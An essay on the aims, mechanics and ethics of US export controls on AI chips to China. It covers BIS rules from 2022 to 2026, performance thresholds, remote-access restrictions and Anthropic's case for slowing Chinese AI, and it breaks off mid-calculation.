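# Slowing China's AI development as a goal of US chip export controls, and the ethics of advising on it

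## How US chip controls on China work

US export controls on AI chips require companies to get a government licence before supplying advanced AI chips, or the tools to make them, to China and certain other countries. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first controls in October 2022. It has rewritten them repeatedly, usually to close a gap, though the government has also let some sales resume. Officials, companies and researchers disagree about whether slowing China's AI development (making its progress later than it would otherwise have been) should be a purpose of the controls, a means to something else, or only a side effect. Some also ask whether it is wrong to hold back another country's technology on purpose, and what the people who advise a government to do it are responsible for. Any view on these questions depends on what the controls restrict,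 which is quite different in December 2026 from what they restricted two years earlier.

### Why chips are a point of control

Training an AI model means repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers to improve the model's outputs. Nearly all of the work is multiplication and addition on large tables of numbers. An ordinary processor does relatively few of these operations at once, while AI chips, many of them descendants of graphics processors (GPUs), do many thousands. Developers train a frontier model, one of the most capable at the time, on tens of thousands of these chips or more, and they also need chips to run the model for users. Compute is the usual word for the computing power used for both.

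Developers also need data and good algorithms, but those can cross a border over the internet, while chips are physical objects and very few companies can make the best ones. The dominant designer, Nvidia, and its rival AMD are American companies that rely on TSMC in Taiwan to make their processors. TSMC uses lithography machines, which print the circuits onto silicon, from ASML in the Netherlands and other tools from American firms such as Applied Materials. The processors also need high-bandwidth memory to supply them with data, and two South Korean companies and one American one make nearly all of it. China has its own chip designers, led by Huawei, but its factories cannot buy the most advanced chipmaking machines.

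A typical Nvidia chip is designed in California, made in Taiwan, and may be sold to a buyer in Malaysia without entering the United States. US law still applies to it. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing*, US jurisdiction covers goods of US origin, goods exported from the United States, foreign goods with at least 25% US content (10% for some destinations), and certain foreign goods that are the "direct product" of US technology. The last category matters most for chips. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains that a chip can fall into it because it follows a US design, because its designers used US software, or because a factory made it on US-designed equipment. Nearly every advanced AI chip meets at least one of these conditions.

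### What a control consists of

The legal basis for the controls is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department keep a list of controlled items and require licences to export them. The Act also exempts the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) from the usual duty to publish a draft rule and take comments, so new rules can bind chip companies immediately. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which concerns Nvidia's H200 chip, took effect the day it was published.

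A licence requirement is less strict than a ban, at least on paper. The exporter applies, BIS and other departments review the application, and the outcome depends heavily on the standard of review. Under a "presumption of denial", officials refuse the application unless the applicant can overcome the presumption. Under "case-by-case" review, they weigh each application on its merits. Moving a chip from the first standard to the second can open a market without removing the chip from any list, and this is how the H200 became available to China.

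Several things can trigger the licence requirement. One is a chip whose performance exceeds a threshold and whose destination is on a restricted list. China is in Country Group D:5, which consists of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including Russia, Iran and North Korea. Macau is listed separately but treated the same way. An end-use rule can also require a licence for a shipment that would otherwise not need one, if the seller knows the buyer will put it to a restricted use. The regulations define "knowledge" to include awareness of a high probability, so a seller's failure to ask questions is a poor defence.

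Whether a supplier needs a licence can also depend on the customer. The Entity List names companies and other bodies for which the government has "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that they have been involved, are involved, or pose a significant risk of becoming involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy (BIS, 2025). Suppliers need a licence to send them US-controlled goods, and BIS often reviews applications with a presumption of denial. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, adds names by majority vote but removes them only by unanimous vote (BIS, 2024).

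### Measuring a chip

US rules measure a chip's power by its total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the numbers processed

The H100, the Nvidia chip behind many of the leading models of 2023 and 2024, performs about 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers (16 binary digits each). This is its "dense" speed. Nvidia also advertises a figure twice as high, which assumes the chip can skip half the work because many of the numbers are zero. Multiplying the dense speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length gives 989.5 × 16 = 15,832.

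Because the score multiplies speed by bit length, a manufacturer cannot raise or lower it simply by quoting a different number format. With 8-bit numbers the H100 runs twice as fast as with 16-bit numbers, at about 1,979 trillion operations per second, and 1,979 × 8 is again 15,832.

In November 2026, BIS set a threshold of 12 million TPP for the computing power that a foreign data center may provide to Chinese and certain other companies without a licence. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so 758 of them, a small cluster by the standards of frontier training, exceed the threshold. National Law Review (2026) puts that at 95 servers of eight chips each, and calculates that 223 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips would be enough.

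Nvidia built the H20 for China. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368. The H200 matches the H100 at 15,832, nearly seven times as much. But TPP leaves out memory, and a chip running a model for users spends much of its time reading from memory. The H20 reads its memory faster than the H100 does, so although it is weak for training, it is considerably better at running models than its TPP suggests. To qualify for BIS's more lenient review, a chip must now meet limits on both memory speed and TPP. The table takes its TPP figures, apart from the H20's, from National Law Review, its limits from BIS, and its memory speeds from the manufacturers' specifications.

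| Chip | TPP | Memory speed (gigabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 6,000 |
| *Limit for case-by-case review, January 2026* | *under 21,000* | *under 6,500* |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | about 8,000 |

### The rules from 2022 to 2025

The October 2022 rules restricted chipmaking equipment and the most powerful AI chips. A chip was restricted if it scored at least 4,800 on the measure later called total processing performance (TPP) and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia soon released versions of its chips for China, the A800 and H800, with slower connections between chips but much the same computing speed.

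BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), issued in October 2023 and in force from 17 November, ended that. BIS replaced the connection-speed test with performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip. It also widened the licensing requirements to 43 countries, to catch chips shipped to China through other countries, and added 13 Chinese AI and chip entities to the Entity List, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) describes. Nvidia redesigned its chips again, and the H20's TPP of 2,368 is just under 2,400, where one of the new restricted bands began.

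A third round of controls, in December 2024, targeted chipmaking. BIS restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, tightened the rules on chipmaking tools and added about 140 names to the Entity List.

BIS never enforced its most ambitious rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, which it issued in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and sorted countries into tiers. It also controlled, for the first time, the export of some model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model (Hogan Lovells, *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, 2025). A customer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. That month, after protests from industry and US allies, the Trump administration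 announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement. The replacement took eighteen months. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says that in the meantime it was uncertain which parts of the old guidance still applied.

The US reversed its policy on direct sales to China within a few months. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any chip that matched the H20's memory or connection speed. Nvidia expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on inventory and commitments. In July Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant the licences, and in August President Trump confirmed a deal giving the government 15% of the revenue.

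### The H200

On 8 December 2025 Trump went further and announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government. BIS put the policy into a rule that took effect on 15 January 2026. The H200 still needs a licence, but BIS now reviews applications case by case if the chip is under the limits in the table, was already on sale in the United States, and meets a list of conditions.

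The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any American customer's order or divert factory capacity from chips for American users. Its total shipments of a product, such as the H200, to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it has shipped for use in the United States. The buyer must screen its own customers and prevent unauthorised remote use. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before they leave the country. BIS expected the change to bring in about 100 more licence applications a year.

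BIS's own summary of the rule doesn't list the 25% share among the conditions, probably because the government collects it as a tariff. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the United States raised tariffs at the same time on chips at the same performance thresholds. Only exports from the United States qualify for the lenient review, so a chip made in Taiwan has to enter the country first, and the government can collect the tariff at the border. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports but not on imports.

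In the January rule, BIS kept the presumption of denial for shipments from third countries and for Chinese companies' operations abroad. A Chinese company can therefore get case-by-case review for H200s bound for Shanghai, but would almost certainly be refused the same chips for its own data center in Malaysia.

### Renting instead of buying

A company that cannot buy a chip may still be able to rent its computing power in someone else's data center, which is called remote access. For years this was mostly open to Chinese companies. BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its regulations, because the provider shipped nothing to the customer. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, and National Law Review attributes much of this to data centers that served customers in China.

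BIS responded with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It announced the rule on 15 November 2026, posted the text the next day and put it into effect on 19 November, with public comments to follow. (The text uses "super intelligence" or "SI", which an executive order has substituted for "artificial intelligence" in official use.) The central provision requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data center if the supplier knows that the data center gives, or will give, companies from China, the other D:5 countries or Macau access to more than 12 million TPP. A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, wherever the company operates. Sites that pool their computing power count as one data center. BIS reviews licence applications case by case.

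The rule still applies after the chips are sold. If a data center later takes on enough Chinese business to cross the threshold, its owner or operator needs a licence, even if it had no part in importing the chips. Owners and operators of data centers already over the threshold have 90 days from the effective date to get one. Suppliers must collect evidence of how a data center screens its customers, including who owns or controls them. If a data center refuses to provide this evidence, BIS will presume that the supplier knew of the forbidden use unless the supplier resolves the doubt first. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the licence requirement also applies when a customer from outside China rents the chips to train models for a Chinese company.

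The new rule requires no licence for systems that only rank or suggest products and content, such as those of online retailers and social media companies, if the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. It also has a large gap for data centers inside the United States. Chips there have not been exported, so the rule's wording, as National Law Review reads it, does not cover Chinese companies that rent them.

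BIS included other measures in the same document. Sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now requires a licence, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there too high. Diversion is the movement of controlled chips to a buyer or country without a licence for them. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports. Foreign factories have fewer ways to show that a chip they make for certain designers falls outside the controls. BIS also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule.

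Parts of the rule may not be lawful. BIS had earlier asked Congress for a statute on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether the 2018 Act supports every part of the rule without it. The October 2023 rule restricted exports "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, and BIS now maintains that those words always covered chips in a third country if a Chinese company used more than half of the data center's computing power. On that reading, companies that interpreted the rule differently for three years are in violation, and BIS advises them to report themselves. Lawyers at Morrison Foerster, which has clients in the industry, call such claims "contestable", and the agency's earlier advice on cloud services gives their objection some force. BIS (2026) also took the unusual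 step of announcing that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of a split between departments.

### Megaspeed, the Nvidia hearing and the bills in Congress

On 23 November 2026, BIS also moved to enforce the controls by putting Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, on the Entity List with six other firms in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. One of the six belongs to the Chinese technology group Alibaba. Megaspeed and its affiliates had imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware by November 2025, according to Bloomberg figures in The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*. The Commerce Department had been looking into Megaspeed since 2024, and the Justice Department is running a criminal investigation. Megaspeed says its business is lawful. BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion as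 its reason for the listing. It did not state that any diversion had occurred, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, resigned on 12 November amid reports linking him to a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspect of being a Chinese intelligence asset. Huang and Beijing reject that suspicion. The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO* reported that Nvidia's board brought him back on the day of the listing, after what the board described as assurances from senior US officials that his return posed no national security risk. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Huang testified that he now believes people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips, according to PBS News's *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).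 He also said that Nvidia had complied with the controls.

Three bills before Congress would change the system. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS explicit power over cloud access, which would settle much of the doubt about the November rule. The House of Representatives passed it by a wide margin in January 2026 (Li 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but it has not become law. The Chip Security Act would require controlled chips to carry security features, including a way to verify their location. The chip industry's trade association opposes it, calling the mechanisms "untested, and potentially infeasible" (SIA 2026). The AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress review and block licences for advanced chips to China, much as it can with major arms sales. Any of the three that has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and need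 to be reintroduced.

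## What the controls have been said to be for

In January 2026 the US government made it possible for Chinese companies to buy the H200 chip. Ten months later it made it harder for the same companies to rent similar chips in Malaysia. Whether those decisions contradict each other depends on what the controls are for. Officials have given different answers since 2021, and one official has given different answers at different times. Most of the answers fall under five aims. People often treat these aims as one, but success is judged differently for each, so a control can achieve one aim and fail at another.

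### Five aims

The most familiar aim is military denial, which means keeping advanced chips away from China's armed forces, weapons laboratories and security services. It succeeds if those bodies have less computing power than they would have had without the controls. Chinese progress in medical AI or video games doesn't undermine this aim, as long as the chips stay with the civilian buyers who ordered them.

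Others, including the AI developer Anthropic, want the controls to preserve a US lead. Success then depends on the gap between the best American and the best Chinese models. That gap grows if American developers speed up, even if nothing changes in China.

Slowing Chinese AI for its own sake is a different aim from lengthening the US lead, though the two can look alike. Suppose the best US models are eight months ahead and a new control delays Chinese developers by four months. Suppose it also costs American chip companies so much revenue that they cut their research, and American AI developers end up four months late as well. The control has then slowed Chinese AI, but the US lead is still eight months. Slowing is also hard to measure, because nobody can observe how fast Chinese AI would have developed with the chips.

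Controls can also be leverage, to be traded for a concession from Beijing, for example on rare-earth minerals. This requires that the controls hurt China and that the US government be willing to lift them. The policy succeeds when Beijing makes the concession, which may well be when the US lets the chips ship to China.

The last aim is to keep China as a dependent customer. Chinese developers would continue to buy American chips and write software for them, and Nvidia would receive money that might otherwise go to Huawei. The measures of success are American chipmakers' revenue and market share, and slow growth among Chinese chipmakers. Rapid progress in Chinese AI is compatible with this aim, provided it happens on American hardware.

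These aims lead to different decisions about Nvidia's H20. An official who wants to slow Chinese AI would refuse to license it, because it runs models well and Chinese companies could use it to serve many more users. An official who wants China to depend on American chips would approve it for the same reason, since Chinese companies will prefer it to Huawei's chips only if it is good. An official who wants to keep chips from China's military would decide based on who the buyer is and whether anyone can check where the chips end up. A negotiator would refuse until Beijing offered something in return. An official who cares only about America's lead would have to estimate whether the sales help American developers more than the chips help Chinese ones, which is the hardest of these questions to answer.

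### Lead time, the Cold War precedent

From 1949 the United States and its allies coordinated their restrictions on technology exports to the Soviet bloc through a committee known as CoCom. American officials expected Soviet engineers to eventually buy, steal or reinvent most of the restricted technology, but controls could protect "lead time", the years between American and Soviet use of a technology. The historians Mario Daniels and John Krige have traced this concept through the postwar controls.

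In a 1976 report for the Pentagon's Defense Science Board, a task force led by Fred Bucy of Texas Instruments concluded that officials should worry less about finished products than about design and manufacturing know-how, because a Soviet ministry that learned to make computers would narrow the technology gap permanently, while one that bought a computer would gain only that machine. Today's restrictions on chipmaking tools rest on much the same reasoning.

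In this scheme, officials delayed the Soviets in order to maintain the American lead. The scheme also had a natural stopping point, because officials could release older goods without shrinking the lead as American technology advanced.

Not everyone accepts that the purpose was so limited. *Export Control as National Security Policy* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2023) collects several replies to Krige and Daniels' essay *Change and Continuity in US Export Control Policy*. A fellow at Yale's Paul Tsai China Center argued that the mission from the start was to keep adversaries "technologically inferior and economically poorer, hence militarily weaker". On this account the civilian economy was itself a target, because armies draw on it. A Harvard researcher added that governments need at least two years' warning of a dangerous technology to agree on international controls. Cold War planners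 might have had that long, since they counted their lead in years, but people who discuss the lead in AI usually count it in months.

### What the law allows

Congress set out the purposes of export controls in the policy clauses of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, now in Title 50 of the U.S. Code. Under the first clause, the government is to use controls only after full consideration of their effect on the American economy, and "only to the extent necessary". It can restrict an item that would add significantly to another country's military potential, to the detriment of US security, or when the restriction would significantly further US foreign policy. Later clauses list more detailed purposes, including preserving America's "qualitative military superiority" and protecting human rights.

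So military denial has explicit support, and keeping a US lead has support too. Congress declared that national security requires American leadership in science, engineering and manufacturing, and that this leadership requires American companies to be competitive in global markets. Officials must keep evaluating whether the controls damage that leadership. Someone who wants tighter controls can cite the need for leadership, but Nvidia can cite the same clause to argue that American companies must be able to compete abroad.

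Slowing another country's technology is not on the list as a purpose in its own right, and neither is bargaining power or government revenue. An official who wanted any of these would have to bring it under the heading of foreign policy. That heading is broad, but the Act also allows officials to use their authority only to further all the listed objectives. BIS's rules have to fit the statute, which is probably one reason they have usually been more cautious than what cabinet members have said in interviews.

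### The Biden administration's reasons

Raimondo headed the Commerce Department, which includes BIS, under President Biden. In September 2021, a year before the first chip controls, she told CNBC that the United States would need Europe's help if it wanted to "slow down China's rate of innovation". She was arguing for alliances and took the goal for granted.

A year later, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, made the clearest break with Cold War practice. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he said the United States had followed a "sliding scale", under which it needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead. He said this was no longer enough for foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, where the country had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". He also said the sanctions on Russia had shown that export controls could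 impose costs on adversaries as well as serve as a preventive tool.

Taken literally, the goal of a lead "as large as possible" means officials can never allow exports of an older chip on the ground that the lead is already long enough. Sullivan did not mention slowing China, and three of the four parts of his strategy concerned investment, talent and alliances. But a country that is already advancing as fast as it can can extend its lead only by slowing its rival.

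BIS issued the first chip controls three weeks after the speech, and gave narrower reasons. It said China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, run autonomous systems and electronic warfare, design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and monitor citizens. It mentioned China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, but only as background. BIS said it intended to limit China's ability to develop AI "for uses that are contrary to" US security and foreign policy interests.

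BIS limited the stated purpose to certain uses, but it applied the licence requirement to all of China and set a presumption of denial for most applications. In its reasons for the chipmaking controls, it attributed this mismatch to "military-civil fusion", China's policy of removing barriers between its civilian and defence industries, which makes it hard to tell what an item is for. If officials cannot separate military buyers from civilian ones, they can keep items from the military only by denying them to nearly everyone. A civilian AI company in Hangzhou therefore loses access to chips under a policy about weapons. BIS did not state in the 2022 text whether delaying such a company was an unfortunate side effect or part of the purpose.

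Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen promised in *Remarks by Secretary of the Treasury Janet L. Yellen*, delivered in April 2023, that US national security measures were not designed to "stifle China's economic and technological modernization". She said that security concerns alone drove the measures, though they might have economic side effects, and that the government would keep them narrow and try to limit the spillovers. Yellen was partly addressing Beijing at a time when the administration wanted better relations, so the speech is weaker evidence of what officials privately wanted than of what they were prepared to defend in public.

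Raimondo took a much harder line that year. She asked for more money for the controls in a speech that Martin reported in *‘We cannot let China get these chips’* (2023). In an interview later in December, she said the chip controls aimed to "stop China from developing frontier artificial intelligence models", according to The Wire China's *The Industry View of U.S. Export Controls* (2024). The Wire China reported that industry confusion about the goal peaked after this. That is understandable, because BIS had written only of China's military modernisation in the rule it issued two months earlier. A company reading the rule would conclude that any effect on a purely commercial chatbot was a regrettable side effect, whereas the interview suggested that such a chatbot was the target.

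A year later Raimondo seemed to abandon the goal. "Trying to hold China back is a fool's errand," she told The Wall Street Journal, and she considered federal funding for American chipmaking more important than export controls (Ward and Fitch, *Raimondo*, 2024). She compared the controls to speed bumps and argued that the only way to beat China was to stay ahead of it (van Gerven, *US Commerce Secretary*, 2025).

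Raimondo changed the order of importance from the 2021 remark, putting the US lead first and treating Chinese delay as a minor contribution to it. This isn't a plain reversal, because "fool's errand" is a judgement about whether holding China back can work, and someone can give up on a goal without deciding it was wrong. Describing the controls as speed bumps also implies that they slow China down.

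Her department nevertheless continued to tighten the controls. Weeks before the interview, BIS had issued rules to "further impair" China's capability to produce advanced chips with military applications, according to *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024), a legal summary. Three weeks after the interview, Raimondo announced the AI Diffusion Rule as a way to keep the most advanced AI technology from foreign adversaries. Nvidia replied that the rule risked "squandering America's hard-won technological advantage", as Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025) reported. Raimondo and Nvidia both appealed to American technological strength but disagreed about which policy would protect it.

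### The Trump administration's reasons

The second Trump administration first gave a reason close to the 2022 one. When it stopped H20 sales in April 2025, Nvidia told investors that the government was worried the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

By July, when the administration promised to let the sales resume, the reasons had changed. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told CNBC that the United States should sell China enough for its developers to become "addicted" to American technology, while keeping the best chips back. This was a blunt statement of the dependent-customer aim. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, treated the H20 controls as leverage, describing them as a "negotiating chip" in that summer's trade talks. The two explanations are compatible for a single sale but not as a lasting policy, because customers have a good reason to find another supplier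 if theirs may cut off the chips again at the next round of talks.

The administration gave a mix of reasons for allowing H200 sales to China. President Trump's announcement, as Pillsbury describes it, made permission conditional on the 25% fee. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* (2026) presented the decision as a way to strengthen national security, and the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, predicted that sales under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Willkie's *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* (2026) interprets the conditions and the accompanying tariffs as a strategy both to keep American superiority in computing capacity and to let American companies expand their business in China.

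The cap on volume supports that reading. BIS limited an exporter's sales to China to a share of its American shipments, so if American purchases double, Chinese purchases can too, and Chinese compute grows with every shipment. This makes sense as a way to stay ahead while still selling chips, but very little sense as a way to slow Chinese AI.

The administration was stricter about chipmaking equipment than about chips. In August 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security withdrew an exemption that had let some foreign companies equip their factories in China without individual licences. It planned to license what the factories needed to keep running, but not anything to expand capacity or upgrade technology. Its stated reason was fairness to American competitors, but selling China chips while withholding the tools to make them would also fit a policy of keeping China as a customer.

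The purpose of the November 2026 rule on remote access is harder to classify. A passage quoted by Holland & Knight says the rule is meant to prevent "certain foreign actors" from using computing power based on US technology to threaten American security and foreign policy interests. The Bureau of Industry and Security added that it wanted to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions, and that it still favoured the worldwide adoption of American technology. The Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) described the rule more bluntly, as a step to limit China's ability to train its best AI models on American chips. The rule's design gives the news agency's description some support. It covers any company with its headquarters in China, whether or not the company has military ties, which is broader than a purely military aim would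 require. It also exempts computing power used only to recommend products and content, which suggests that the aim was not to hold back China's internet economy.

The rule may also have been a bargaining move. The administration released it as Trump set off to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a news report, says that Trump often threatens or takes action on technology before such meetings. It also mentions pressure on Lutnick to toughen the controls after claims that the Commerce Department had ignored smuggling, which could explain the timing just as well. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, and WilmerHale sees signs of a split between departments, so the people involved may not all have had the same purpose.

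### End, means and side effect

People can support the same export control and expect the same delay to Chinese AI but have different goals. Some want the delay as an end in itself. Others want it as a means to something else, such as a longer US lead or a weaker Chinese military. For others, the delay is a side effect that they expect but do not need.

Two questions show, in most cases, whether slowing Chinese AI is an end, a means or a side effect of a control. The first is whether the policy could still succeed if the control took effect and did not delay Chinese AI at all. If it could, slowing is a side effect, and if not, it is an end or a means. The second is whether someone would still want the delay if the government could achieve its further goal without it. If so, they want the delay as an end, and if not, only as a means.

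For Yellen, slowing China's AI development is a side effect. If inspectors could guarantee that no chip would ever reach the Chinese military or security services, her stated reasons would not justify refusing a sale. Sullivan's still would, because a civilian competitor with better chips also narrows the lead, so his position is most naturally read as treating slowing as a means to an end. Raimondo's 2023 description of the aim comes closest to treating slowing as an end in itself, though the security reasons she gave elsewhere suggest that she too saw it as a means. Almost no official on the public record wanted to slow Chinese AI for its own sake.

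Whether an aim requires slowing China's AI development can depend on the facts. If officials can tell military buyers from civilian ones, they can deny chips to the military without a general slowdown. If they believe that any strong Chinese model will soon serve the army, holding back civilian AI becomes their way of holding back the army. Those who want China to remain a dependent customer for US chips need to slow its chipmakers, but can be content to see its AI developers speed up. Those who want leverage rely on the threat of delay, and a successful bargain may remove the delay altogether.

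Many moral philosophers think it matters whether someone intends a harm or merely foresees it, and officials have an obvious motive to say they merely foresee it. Their conduct is a partial check on that claim, because people who regard a harm as a side effect usually try to reduce it when they can do so without giving up much. The 2026 exemption for recommendation systems looks like such an attempt. But slowing China was not merely a side effect of the December 2024 rules, at least in chipmaking, because the rules would have failed if China's factories had kept improving at the same pace.

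## The case for slowing China to protect a democratic lead

Officials have seldom explained at length why slowing Chinese AI would be worthwhile. Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, has done so several times. It sees the delay as a way to keep democracies ahead during the few years when it believes AI will change the balance of power.

Anthropic also competes with Chinese laboratories. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the newsletter ChinaTalk in February 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek was a new competitor to the few American companies at the frontier. In July 2026 another Chinese company, Moonshot, released a model that ranked above most of Anthropic's and OpenAI's, according to *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models* (2026). Keeping chips from these companies would help Anthropic's business even if its argument for doing so were wrong,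 and The Decoder reports that critics accuse Anthropic of stoking fears to limit competition. Anthropic has given up some revenue for its position. Tarun Chhabra, its head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee in *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025) that it no longer serves majority Chinese-owned companies anywhere. But this ban is weaker evidence of sacrifice than it seems, because it also makes Claude harder for rivals to copy.

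### The argument step by step

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei imagines a data center that does the work of 100 million geniuses. A government could, for example, assign 10 million of them to military strategy and 10 million to weapons research. He thinks a country three years behind such a rival could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. The News International's *Anthropic CEO urges US to block AI chip sales to China* reports that he also considers parity dangerous, and less stable between two AI powers than between two nuclear ones, because each AI power might believe it could win.

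So far the best evidence comes from hacking. Chhabra described a campaign in September 2025 in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding tool against about 30 organisations, with the AI doing 80 to 90% of the tactical work. This supports the claim that AI is becoming a weapon, but it is weaker evidence for chip controls, because the attackers used an American model on American chips.

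The argument also depends on who would hold this power. Dictators have always needed large numbers of people to watch and arrest others, and some of those people refuse. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) warns that AI could do this work itself, so that a regime would no longer depend on its enforcers. Its main example is Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric records and monitoring of communications. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Amodei as writing that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me". Chhabra and Anthropic both insist that they object to China's system of government, not its people.

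Of the problems a US lead is meant to address, it does least about repression inside China. The government built its system of repression in Xinjiang without frontier models, and staying two years behind would only delay each new surveillance tool by two years. That delay helps the people living under the system only if something else changes in the meantime. The argument is stronger for coercion abroad, where the outcome may depend on whose AI is better, but Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, doubts that too. In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he calls it a big leap from China keeping pace in AI to entrenched repression around the world, and compares that reasoning to the old belief that the internet would make countries democratic.

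Chhabra conceded that China has more spare electricity than the United States, a much larger manufacturing base and a formidable pool of researchers. In 2024 China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity, over ten times as much as the United States. But China lacks chips, which the US government can withhold. Chhabra called access to chips and the tools to make them the "most significant, controllable factor" in whether China catches up.

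When DeepSeek released strong, cheaply trained models in January 2025, chips seemed to matter less. Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* argues that they matter as much as before, because developers spend what they save on training better models, which are worth far more. In his illustrative numbers, a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%. If efficiency doubles, the 40% model costs only $5 million, but a developer with $10 million still spends all of it to get a better model. If American and Chinese developers both make this gain, the side with ten times the compute can still train a model that solves 20 percentage points more of the tasks.

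Amodei expected some smuggling. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 advanced chips, worth around $1 billion, an amount smugglers can hide. But he thought AI smarter than almost all humans would take millions of chips, far too many to hide. Chris McGuire, who worked on chip policy in the Biden White House, also expects the controls to hurt China more as training runs grow. On a 2026 Council on Foreign Relations podcast, *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, he said China might not have enough compute by 2027 or 2028 to train a frontier model in a reasonable time.

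All this would only delay China, so supporters also have to explain why a delay could have a permanent effect. Amodei distinguished a "bipolar" world, in which both countries have very powerful AI, from a "unipolar" one, in which only the United States and its allies do. The unipolar world might not last, but because AI can help build better AI, he saw at least a possibility that a temporary lead would become durable. Some in the industry were much more confident. Sebastian Mallaby, who interviewed McGuire for the Council on Foreign Relations, recalled the head of a major laboratory telling him a few years earlier that slowing China for three or four years would be enough, because by then the contest would be over.

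Amodei worries little about China making its own chips because he expects the critical period to come first. He told ChinaTalk that China would probably catch up in 10 to 15 years, but that the critical period would come by 2030. His argument still holds if that date is off by a year or two, but if the period comes ten years later than he expects, the controls may have given China a reason to build a chip industry in time for it.

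### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

In the first scenario of *2028*, the US government has tightened the controls, the best American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's, and the gap is growing. When an American laboratory makes a large advance in 2028, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. Democracies use the time to set rules for AI, much of the world economy runs on American models, and the US can use its advantage to seek Beijing's cooperation on AI governance and trade.

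In the second scenario, the US government has left the loopholes open and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Chinese companies train on smuggled chips, licensed chips and chips rented abroad. They also copy American models through distillation, training their own models on the outputs of stronger ones. They can meet demand at home with American chips, so China can export its own older chips to poorer countries, where Huawei and Alibaba run cheap data centers. The Chinese government adopts AI quickly enough to make up for slightly weaker models.

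Anthropic asks for tighter controls on chips and chipmaking tools, action against distillation, and support for exports of American AI. It writes that the tighter controls would "lower China's compute ceiling and correspondingly slow their AI advances". It presents slowing China as the way to sustain and widen the lead, rather than as a side effect. The November 2026 rule on remote access has since partly closed one of the loopholes Anthropic listed.

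Anthropic does not show how it arrived at 12 to 24 months, but a rough calculation gives something similar. It cites an estimate that, with stricter controls, America would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. In January 2025 Amodei guessed that better methods made training about four times as efficient each year. If a Chinese developer has one-eleventh of an American rival's compute, and its compute does not grow, it can match a given American model once efficiency has risen elevenfold:

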